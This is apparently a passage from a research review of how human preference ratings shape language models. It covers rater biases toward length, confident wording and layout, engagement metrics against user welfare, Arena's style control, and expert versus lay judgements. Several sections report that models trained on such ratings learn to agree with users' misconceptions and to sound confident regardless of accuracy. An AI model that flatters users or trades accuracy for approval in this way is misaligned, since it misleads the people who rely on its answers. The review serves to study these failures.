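Much of the improvement, especially for Mistral, came from imitating a stronger model. Using the complaint helped on the short questions, but on the complex ones it did worse than ignoring the complaint. After training on LMSYS, using the complaint again did worse on WildBench, and on MT-Bench it helped only Vicuna.

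Hindsight may explain this, since someone might want the axis labelled only after seeing the chart. The complaint is then a new request and isn't evidence of what the first answer should have been. A comparison on the LMSYS prompts supports this explanation. A reward model rated the answer that used the complaint higher 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was given just the original prompt. A model that learns to add things nobody asked for may do badly when the prompt already contains detailed instructions, which is one of the explanations Liu and colleagues suggest. Language models did all the grading, so we don't know whether the users who complained would have preferred the new answers.

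### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues recorded where 59 crowdworkers looked and moved the mouse as they read chatbot answers in 1,336 question-and-answer sessions. The workers chose topics from Wikipedia and asked at least three questions about each. In about half of the sessions, they saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Software logged the mouse's position about ten times a second and estimated gaze from the worker's webcam.

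Reward models that saw only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A simple model that also used mouse and gaze data was right 64% of the time, or 63% without the gaze data. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, which people had to scroll through. Behavioural data was more useful here than in PRISM-X, which used cruder measures.

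The researchers then used the predicted preferences to tune eight small language models with variants of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10, both before and after tuning.

| Source of the preferences | Average gain in score |
| --- | --- |
| Workers' own ratings | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions from mouse data | 0.35 |
| Predictions from mouse and gaze data | 0.19 |

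Predicted ratings worked better than the real ones partly because they came with a level of confidence, so training could put more weight on the clear cases. The workers' ratings had no such information. The most accurate predictor didn't produce the best models, and Chang and colleagues suspect that it had fitted noise in the gaze data. In a check with human judges, the judges favoured the models tuned on mouse and gaze data over those tuned on text alone. But the check covered only 30 prompts and one language model, and left out the mouse-only version that had done best.

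The study used mouse data to predict which answers workers said they preferred, so it doesn't really test revealed preference against stated preference. If workers chose a fluent answer containing a false claim, a perfect predictor would reproduce that choice. The workers were also working for pay and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, so they may have read differently from ordinary users. A reward model that needs mouse data can't score a new answer until somebody has read it. Companies could collect this data from their users on a huge scale, perhaps without meaningful consent, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their work might encourage this.

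### Using something more and valuing it less

A correction for missing data assumes that people act on what they like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps while hoping that the host won't refill it, but a host who judged by the guest's behaviour would bring more.

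Their mathematical model concerns online feeds, and treats a user as having an impulsive side and a side that plans ahead. Each item, such as a video, gives the planning side an average value of $v$ until it has had enough. Spending time on an item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the planning side still wants more with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side can keep the user there, with probability $p$ for each further item. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value $S$ of a session are

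$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items that the user wants and the second covers the extra ones. With $W = 1$, some invented products compare as follows:

| Product | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
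| More tempting | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Slower to give people what they came for | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

A company that measured only session length would consider all three changes equally successful, but two of them leave users worse off. The slower product lengthens sessions even when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Similarly, a chatbot that takes five attempts to fix a spreadsheet gets more messages than one that fixes it the first time.

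In the model, only the planning side's preferences count as the user's real ones. Someone who enjoys an aimless late-night conversation may not consider it a waste of time. People are also probably less likely to fix spreadsheets on impulse than to watch videos, so the worry about temptation seems most relevant to chatbots that people use for company or entertainment.

Defenders of behavioural signals can reply that companies should use slower ones, such as retention. In the model, impulse affects only whether someone carries on, while the planning side decides whether to visit at all. If the original product became more tempting, sessions would grow from two items to as many as six, where $p$ is 0.8 and the net value is zero. If it became any more tempting, the user would stop visiting, and a company that tracked retention would notice.

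By then the user has lost all the value they used to get. At $p = 0.75$, the value of a session has fallen from 4 to 1, but they still visit because 1 is better than nothing. A company that makes sessions as long as it can without driving users away ends up making a visit worth nothing to them. The model also leaves out addiction, in which past use changes what a person wants later, so even the decision to come back may be a poor guide.

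Retention is hard to train on, too. Han and colleagues report that signals that are very long-term or don't depend on a particular response can be much harder to predict than hearts. People also come back for reasons unrelated to quality, for example because their employer pays for the product or because it holds their old conversations.

Research on recommender systems offers some support for the slower signals. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that relabelling signs that users were only tolerating content improved retention and reduced wasted effort. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds in a theoretical model that optimising for engagement can leave users much worse off. In the same model, a platform that gives enough weight to future outcomes can get close to the best possible result for both engagement and users by recommending some riskier items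 alongside the popular ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using small surveys of stated preferences to check when behaviour is a good guide. If people report being happier after longer sessions, the company can rely on session length with more confidence. It can also ask how many items people had meant to view. Users of the more tempting product would say two when they had viewed five, and the three extra items imply that $p$ is 0.75.

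## Which features of an output raters reward

Raters often can't explain their choices, so besides asking them what they want, researchers compare the outputs they picked with the ones they rejected. A rater may pick a reply because it is accurate, or because it is long, confident and neatly laid out, as accurate replies often are. Both choices look the same in the data, so a model trained on them may learn to write long, confident, neat replies whether or not they are accurate.

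### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran an early experiment on tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They began with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, and another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the prompt lowered it much less.

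The error checks weren't fully reliable either. To test the crowdworkers' attention, the researchers sometimes showed them texts that a model had written for a different prompt. These texts were off topic but no more likely to be false. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, so a bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of unrelated qualities.

The researchers then varied the tone with instructions that the crowdworkers couldn't see. They asked the models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain tone. In another pair of instructions, they asked for either technical language or words suitable for a child. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves.

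Crowdworkers missed many factual errors and misstatements, and missed more when the wording was assertive. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Technical texts also had fewer factual errors, but the crowdworkers didn't notice the difference.

The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own checks, which could have influenced them. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since the cautious one raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers had to exclude refusals from the comparison. Assertiveness and overall scores had a correlation of 0.68, but people may also call a text assertive because they already think it is good.

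### Length and agreement with the user

Length is the best-documented influence on ratings. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to questions. The model predicted other choices from the same dataset with 61.5% accuracy. When the training data was balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Balancing may also have reduced the amount of training data, which could explain part of the drop. On technical questions, where the better answer was the one with more upvotes, accuracy fell only from 70% to 62%, so those votes contained more information besides length.

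Singhal and colleagues also tuned a model with a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT questions, the tuned model beat the untuned one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. But the judges were language models simulating human raters, and they may favour length themselves. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another dataset, BeaverTails. Language models described the kind of person who would prefer each reply, and words such as "meticulous" were typical for the chosen replies and "concise" for the rejected ones.

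Raters also reward replies that agree with the user. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used GPT-4 to label the features of about 15,000 of the company's human comparisons. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that supported a user's misconception to one that corrected it.

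### What people say they value

Raters' stated priorities could show whether some of them knowingly value length or agreement. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM dataset to compare what 1,396 people said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. Before using the models, participants had scored the importance of seven attributes: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, covering several viewpoints and reflecting the participant's values.

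The researchers measured twelve features of each reply's text. Seven were meant to represent the attributes in the survey, and the other five were things the survey hadn't asked about. They compared replies to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen. These are some of the results, on the 100-point rating scale:

| Feature of the reply | In the survey? | Points per standard deviation |
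| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | Yes | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although nobody had asked participants about it. The twelve features explained only a modest part of the variation in ratings between replies to the same prompt. The model and the position of the reply accounted for 19.5% of this variation, and adding all twelve features raised the figure to 25.6%.

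Chen and colleagues then tested whether people gave more weight to the attributes they had called important. They let each person's weight on a feature be

$$\text{weight} = \beta + \gamma S$$

where $\beta$ is the weight for someone of average priorities and $S$ is how important this person considers the attribute compared with the others. If people reward what they say they value, $\gamma$ should be positive. The average across the seven text measures was 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so there was no clear relationship.

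The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured each model's attributes using other people's opinions. After each conversation, participants had said how factual, creative and so on their favourite reply seemed. The researchers averaged half of the participants' answers for each model and compared these averages with the other half's ratings. People who considered helpfulness especially important tended to give higher scores to models that others had found helpful. The average $\gamma$ across the attributes was 0.93. When the researchers mismatched the attributes on purpose, for example by comparing a priority for helpfulness with how safe a model seemed, the average fell to −0.06.

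One likely reason is that the text measures were poor substitutes for what people perceived. For example, the researchers measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relationship with how factual a reply seemed to participants. Length had a stronger relationship, so someone who wants facts may reward long replies because they look factual, without particularly wanting length.

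The averages also had a statistical advantage, because an average of many people's opinions is steadier than a measure of one reply's wording. Models that seemed strong on one attribute usually seemed strong on the others. When the researchers removed this general impression of quality, the average $\gamma$ fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly above zero. Nobody checked whether the replies were true. People who asked for accuracy may have rewarded replies that seemed accurate to them and to others, and everyone could have believed the same confidently stated mistakes.

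Participants' written comments were more informative about length. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, and people who had asked for more detail gave it more weight. The relative importance of their general priorities didn't predict this. The software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of such requests, so a better search might show a stronger or weaker relationship. Still, a developer who wants to know how long replies should be would probably learn more by asking users about length than by asking whether they value helpfulness.

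### Why personal information helped so little

A model that treated all raters alike correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of replies. Chen and colleagues tried adding personal information in a dozen ways, including raters' stated priorities, written comments and other ratings. The largest improvement was 0.13 percentage points, although the true gain could be as high as about 0.3. Adding demographics made the predictions worse. A more flexible model with no personal information improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

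People still differ in what they prefer. The estimated weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies, other things being equal. The rest prefer longer replies to varying degrees, which changes the predicted gap between two replies' scores but often not which one scores higher. Person-specific weights improved predictions of the scores but not of the replies' order.

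The typical participant held only six conversations, too few to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. Separate estimates from two halves of each person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02. The correlations were also close to zero in simulations where people did differ by the estimated amounts. PRISM-X tuned models on the same people's ratings and found little gain from tuning to individuals.

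*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their reading tastes and then had each compare 100 pairs of short literary passages. Readers who saw the same pairs barely agreed, with an average kappa of 0.14. The best model trained on one reader's own choices predicted that reader's other choices with 76% accuracy. The best model that also used stated tastes was 62% accurate.

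The gap is less impressive than it looks. Chung and colleagues got the 76% by testing the model on ten choices after each of ten rounds of training and keeping the best result. The best of ten sets of ten coin flips would average about 74%. The actual inflation is probably smaller because successive rounds of training resemble each other. But a simpler model trained on the reader's own choices, with no best round to pick, also got 62%. The model that used stated tastes did about as well (63%) on readers whose choices it had never seen. It may mostly have learned tastes that readers share, in which case the survey contributed little.

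### Finding features without choosing them first

A list chosen in advance can miss features the researchers didn't think of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found features automatically in seven preference datasets. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to reconstruct each difference from about four of 32 recurring patterns.

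To find out what a pattern meant, a language model read five pairs in which it was strong and wrote a short description. Another model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept it only if the results matched the pattern well enough. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, with length held constant. These are some of the changes, in percentage points:

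| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's early data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
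| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

These results suggest that the earlier findings about confidence and agreement don't apply to every dataset. Reddit users tended to vote for definite answers, but PRISM participants, who often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, preferred balance and disliked models that wouldn't engage. Reddit users favoured critical replies, while Community Alignment's raters disliked them. A developer who combines these datasets may train a model on contradictory preferences.

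The result for sustainability is an example of a misleading cue. Three quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so general hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues read some of the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model could learn to penalise the subject even when it is relevant, such as when someone asks how to insulate a house.

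Arena voters' dislike of refusals is harder to call an error. In the strongest examples, one model correctly refused a harmful request, the other usually complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the second. When the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these choices and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. The voters may well have got what they wanted, and the main objection is that other people could be harmed. Voters also favoured sexual role-play between adults, which Movva and colleagues include among the potentially unsafe preferences, but the case for overruling voters is weaker there.

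The features captured about two thirds of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieved. They also matched many of the reasons that Community Alignment's raters gave for their choices. But the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, and embeddings are unlikely to represent whether a claim is true, so the method couldn't show how much raters reward accuracy. It also finds correlations, so raters may be responding to something else that correlates with a feature. A dataset can only reveal preferences about things that differ between its replies, so one in which both replies are always polite can't show how much people value politeness.

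Community Alignment has enough ratings from some people to study individual differences. Most raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting for this preference alone raised AUC, a measure of how well a model separates chosen replies from rejected ones, by up to 1.1 percentage points after 16 conversations per person. AUC isn't directly comparable to the accuracy reported by Chen and colleagues, but personal information seems more useful when people want opposite things and have given enough ratings to show it.

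### Style control on voting leaderboards

Arena uses votes to rank models, so a model could gain places by writing longer replies with more headings. In 2024 its researchers introduced style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k\right)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two models' strengths, and $z_k$ is the normalised difference between their replies in feature $k$, such as length or the number of headings. The votes can determine both the strengths and the weights $\beta_k$ because the same two models are compared many times and neither always writes the longer reply. If longer replies tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the weight on length will be positive. The leaderboard ranks the models by $\theta$ alone.

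Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, applied the method to about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and found a weight of 0.334 on length. If models A and B are equally good but A's replies are longer by one unit of $z$, A will win about 58% of the votes. Without style control, A would score 58 points higher than B on Arena's leaderboard scale. With style control, they would tie. When Arena first adjusted its rankings for style, GPT-4o mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

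Style control adjusts only for the features it includes, so a version that counts headings and words won't detect flattery, agreement with the user or unjustified confidence. The usual version also gives each feature the same weight for every kind of question. In Search Arena the weight on length was only 0.156 for simple factual questions, so the overall weight would overcorrect for length on those questions. If longer replies win because they contain more useful information, the adjustment removes credit that a model deserves. The adjustment applies to the ranking, so a developer who trains on the original votes still trains on whatever influenced those votes.

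Miroyan and colleagues also found that replies with more citations got more votes. They had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. By the formula, an extra unit of either would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 57%. Contradictory citations had no clear effect. Many users probably take citations as a sign of care without opening the links.

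Those two similar numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The check covered only about 800 conversations, and its "irrelevant" category included loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond their source. Replies with more citations may also have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure. Voters weren't choosing at random, since three experts agreed with them on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties. A researcher could test the effect of citations directly by adding irrelevant links to half of the replies and leaving the text unchanged.

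### Attractive pictures and accurate ones

People comparing images may choose an attractive picture that leaves out something they asked for. Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset that Yuval Kirstain and colleagues released in 2023, comes from a website where people typed their own prompts, saw two generated pictures and chose one or declared a tie. When the researchers tested several automatic scores against these choices, a popular aesthetics score that ignores the prompt did no better than chance, at about 57%. A score for how well the picture matched the prompt was right about 61% of the time, and a model trained on the choices was right about 70% of the time.

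Users therefore seem to have paid some attention to the prompt. But the aesthetics score's failure doesn't show that looks were unimportant, because the score reflected other people's taste and the two pictures may often have looked equally polished. When Bram Wallace and colleagues tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on Pick-a-Pic in 2023, human judges favoured the results for both their appearance and how well they matched the prompt. Training on overall choices didn't require giving up one for the other, at least on average.

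An average could still hide a problem with demanding prompts, such as one that specifies three red cups to the left of a sleeping dog. Some later datasets make this easier to investigate by collecting separate judgments of a picture's quality and its match to the prompt. For ImageReward, also from 2023, trained annotators scored both before ranking the pictures. In a 2024 dataset from researchers at Google and elsewhere, annotators also marked the words in the prompt that a picture failed to show. A more direct test would ask people to choose between an attractive picture with one cup missing and a plainer picture with all three.

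### Separating benefit from bias

Longer replies often say more. Half of the PRISM replies that Chen and colleagues studied had 57 words or fewer, so an extra sentence could easily have been useful. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked for more detail at least once, and only 7% asked for less. Raters also seem to adjust to the task, since length mattered less for factual questions in Search Arena and more in PRISM when the prompt was long. Lists can help someone following repair instructions, and a kind tone may make advice easier for a frightened patient to take in.

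Raters also respond to qualities other than length. *Beyond Correctness* introduces 1,800 human choices between pieces of creative writing matched for length and factual accuracy. Ordinary reward models predicted 52.7% of the choices correctly, barely better than chance. Reward models that reasoned before choosing predicted 81.8% correctly, so the choices did follow a pattern.

To find out how much of the preference for length is bias, a researcher could write several versions of the same reply. One is short, one repeats the same information in more words, and one uses the extra words for steps that the reader needs. Suppose people made these choices:

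| Longer version | Chosen over the short one |
| --- | --- |
| Repeats the same information | 60% |
| Adds useful steps | 70% |

The Bradley-Terry formula puts the padded version 0.41 points ahead of the short one and the useful version 0.85 points ahead. Padding alone would account for about half of the useful version's advantage. The preference for padding might not be bias, because repetition can make instructions easier to follow. The researcher could check by giving each person one version and measuring how well they complete the task.

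Confident wording needs a different test, because changing "is" to "may be" also changes the claim. A researcher could present true and false claims in both confident and cautious wording. If confident wording raises belief in true claims from 70% to 80% and in false ones from 30% to 40%, it has made readers more trusting but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Trusting a confident tone would make sense if the model used it mainly when it was right, so the researcher would also need to check whether it does.

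Raters' preference for replies that agree with the user is harder to test than their preference for length or layout, because researchers can't assign people their real opinions. They can keep a reply the same and change the opinion in the prompt, but then the rater is judging a reply to somebody else. With length and layout, researchers can show raters what influenced them and let them choose again. Some will switch to the shorter reply, but others may keep the padded one because they find it more pleasant to read, and a developer would have little reason to correct them.

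## Where experts and lay raters disagree

A lay rater who knowingly chooses a padded reply because it is pleasant to read hasn't made a mistake, even though a writing teacher might choose the shorter one. How much such disagreement matters to a developer depends on how often experts and lay raters choose different outputs, and whether experts' judgements are more consistent. Frequent disagreement or greater consistency wouldn't prove that the experts are right. The most detailed comparison of the two groups comes from fiction, where there is no correct answer.

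### Writing students and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, they worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model for each of 30 living authors on that author's complete works.

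Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw a passage by the author being imitated and chose the closer imitation. Three of the 28 writers and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair. No writer judged a pair containing their own work. The general readers came from a pool of 516 people with college degrees.

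| | Trained readers choosing AI | Trained readers' kappa | General readers choosing AI | General readers' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned models, style | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |

With prompted models, the two groups took opposite sides on quality. After fine-tuning, both preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin.

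Chakrabarty and colleagues report these preferences as odds ratios, which make them look stronger than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, this is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The formula reproduces the researchers' percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the table uses it for the prompted ones. Trained readers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as a roughly eight-fold preference for human writing. But this ratio means they chose the human passage about 73% of the time, or less than three times as often as the AI passage.

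A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers agreed on about 55% of pairs. Their choices weren't all random, since they favoured AI overall. As with the vote of 73 to 27, they may have shared a mild preference or had firm but conflicting tastes. It's unclear which, because nobody asked them to judge a pair twice.

Trained readers agreed more about quality after the AI was fine-tuned, although their choices were split 58 to 42. They mostly agreed on which pairs had the better AI passage, so they weren't simply favoring or rejecting AI writing. However, the 90 pairs contained only 30 different AI passages, and a few very good or very bad ones could explain much of the agreement.

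The verdict may have changed partly because fine-tuning removed the usual signs of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Trained readers tended to reject prompted passages with high detection scores, but given those rates, this is close to restating that they preferred human writing. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection scores and the readers' choices. They may have disliked the clichés themselves, or they may have guessed that a passage was AI and marked it down for that reason.

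The groups differed in more than training. The trained readers earned $75 or $100 for every ten comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The trained readers had also attempted the same writing task. They may have read more carefully as well as more expertly.

### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, added 131 lay judges and analysed the readers' explanations. The expert results involve the same 28 writers, numbers of pairs and kappas as before, so they appear to be the earlier judgements counted by majority vote, not an independent replication. With prompted models, the majority of three experts favoured the human passage in 82.7% of pairs. This is higher than the 73% of individual choices because a majority vote leaves out dissenting votes.

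The lay majority favoured the prompted models' passages in 56% of 150 pairs, which could easily be chance. After fine-tuning, the expert majority favoured the AI passages on quality in 62% of pairs and the lay majority did so in 69%. That difference could also be chance, but there was a clear difference in the comparison with 516 general readers.

Lay judges often said a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and were more likely to discuss the narrator's point of view or quote particular lines. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The complaint is reasonable as a statement of taste, but it would be a poor reason to call the passage a bad imitation.

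Experts often gave the same reasons for their preferences. For example, two compared imitations of Annie Ernaux in which a working-class girl watches a wealthier one in a restaurant. Both preferred the version in which the narrator mentions that she didn't yet know what yogurt was, and criticised the other for explaining too much. Two experts who object to the same thing are probably responding to something in the text, although people can invent reasons after choosing, as they did in the experiment with identical stockings.

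A few weeks later, the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of their preferred passages were written by AI. Some defended their choices, and others began to doubt their criteria. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and passed over something more unusual. The interviews concentrated on cases where the writers had preferred the AI passage, so they couldn't show whether the writers would have been equally doubtful about choosing a human one.

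### Why earlier studies reached opposite results

Before these experiments, some researchers had found that readers preferred AI fiction and others that they strongly preferred human work. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five datasets with 101 readers and 1,471 stories. They report how often readers preferred AI in four of them:

| Readers | Texts compared | Preferred AI |
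| --- | --- | --- |
| Business students | Film synopses by a small language model and by ordinary writers | 58% |
| Literature students | Stories by 12 models and by writing students | 23% |
| Literary critics | Film synopses by GPT-4 and by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
| Critics and professional writers | Stories by three models and from *The New Yorker* | 2% |

Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of topics and variation in emotional tone. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader had scored higher, and recorded how much the model relied on each feature. They then used software to sort the readers into two groups using only these weights, with no information about who was an expert.

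One group consisted mainly of lay readers, whose scores depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. They tended to like elaborate sentences and varied words, as long as the text was still easy to read. Most of the experts were in the other group, whose scores depended more on themes, sentence rhythm and changes of emotion. The texts experts liked were less uniformly cheerful and had looser links between neighbouring sentences. The literature students were split between the groups.

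These differences could explain the conflicting results, but the readers in each dataset also judged different texts. If the groups had swapped texts, the business students might have preferred Pron to GPT-4, and the critics might have been unimpressed by the ordinary writers. The weights also depend on the texts, because a reader can't reward varied rhythm if every story has much the same rhythm. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same passages, so their experiment is better evidence that the readers themselves differ.

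Experts sometimes prefer prose edited by a language model to the human original. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 20 researchers in natural language processing compared 200 paragraphs from papers published before ChatGPT with versions that GPT-3.5 had edited. Two researchers judged each pair on a scale where 1 meant a slight preference and 2 a strong one. On average, they favoured the edited version by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. The preference was smaller for authenticity (0.12), and for trustworthiness it could be due to chance.

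In interviews, five participants were generally negative about AI writing, which suggests that experts' stated opinions can also predict their ratings poorly. But Miletić and Falk had selected pairs that differed a lot and removed those with obvious AI artefacts, which may have favoured the edited versions. The participants were experts in the subject, not in prose style. They rated the reading experience, not whether the edited paragraph still described the research correctly. The study had no lay readers for comparison.

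### Medicine, emotional support and law

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions written as patients might ask them. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and rated ChatGPT best. The laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete. But the study measured accuracy by the physicians' own opinions, and most of the five were still in specialist training.

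Experts' preferences can also differ by seniority. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers by AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, with the case authors' reference answers. Residents, the most junior, preferred AMIE 67% of the time, fellows 55% and consultants 36%. The consultants may have caught errors that the others missed, or they may have preferred answers that resembled their own. When the doctors scored the answers separately, they judged that AMIE included the probable diagnosis more often than the case authors did (91% against 80%). Those scores came from the same raters, so they can't show which group chose best.

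Some comparisons of expert and lay ratings provide little evidence. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports that people with a medical background found simplified answers harder to understand than other people did, scoring them 3.50 out of 5 against 4.78. But the average of all 49 ratings was 4.76, so the medical group can have given only one or two of them. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated whether answers were clear, trustworthy and supportive, while medical professionals rated accuracy, style and precision, so any gap between their scores could be due to the different questions.

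In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay raters about the same behaviour. They had GPT-5.6 reply to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post once as usual, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more comforting. The model was more likely to endorse the poster's account of who was to blame when it replied as a friend, and more likely to suggest another way of seeing it when it replied as a therapist.

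Most lay raters spotted only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified, although they seldom saw endorsement where there was none. They also rated the three kinds of reply as similarly helpful, so a developer relying on their ratings would have little reason to prefer the therapist. Here too the standard was expert opinion, and the study didn't measure what happened to anyone who received such a reply. Some of the posters may also have been right about who was to blame.

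Very few studies have had laypeople and experts rate the same legal advice or code. *LexPilot* (2026) suggests why their ratings of legal advice might differ. Eight law students and eight other students read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as important, and the others included 68.1%. People who don't know that a fact matters can't easily tell that an answer has ignored it. With code, a layperson can see whether a web page loads, and tests can check much of the rest, but both may miss a security flaw.

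### Agreement as evidence

Experts aren't always more consistent than other people. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 American physicians compared AI answers to questions in their own specialties. They agreed on 74% to 77% of comparisons, depending on which quality they were judging. That is only slightly above the 72% to 73% agreement among the contractors in OpenAI's early projects, though the tasks were very different.

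Agreement varies with the criterion being rated. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports Krippendorff's alpha for SummEval, a set of ratings of machine-written news summaries. Experts' alpha was 0.80 for consistency with the article, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. Crowdworkers' alpha was about 0.5 on every criterion, so they agreed with one another about relevance more than the experts did. Agreement between experts and crowdworkers never exceeded 0.25. Each group applied its own standard fairly consistently, but at least one of those standards must have measured the criteria poorly.

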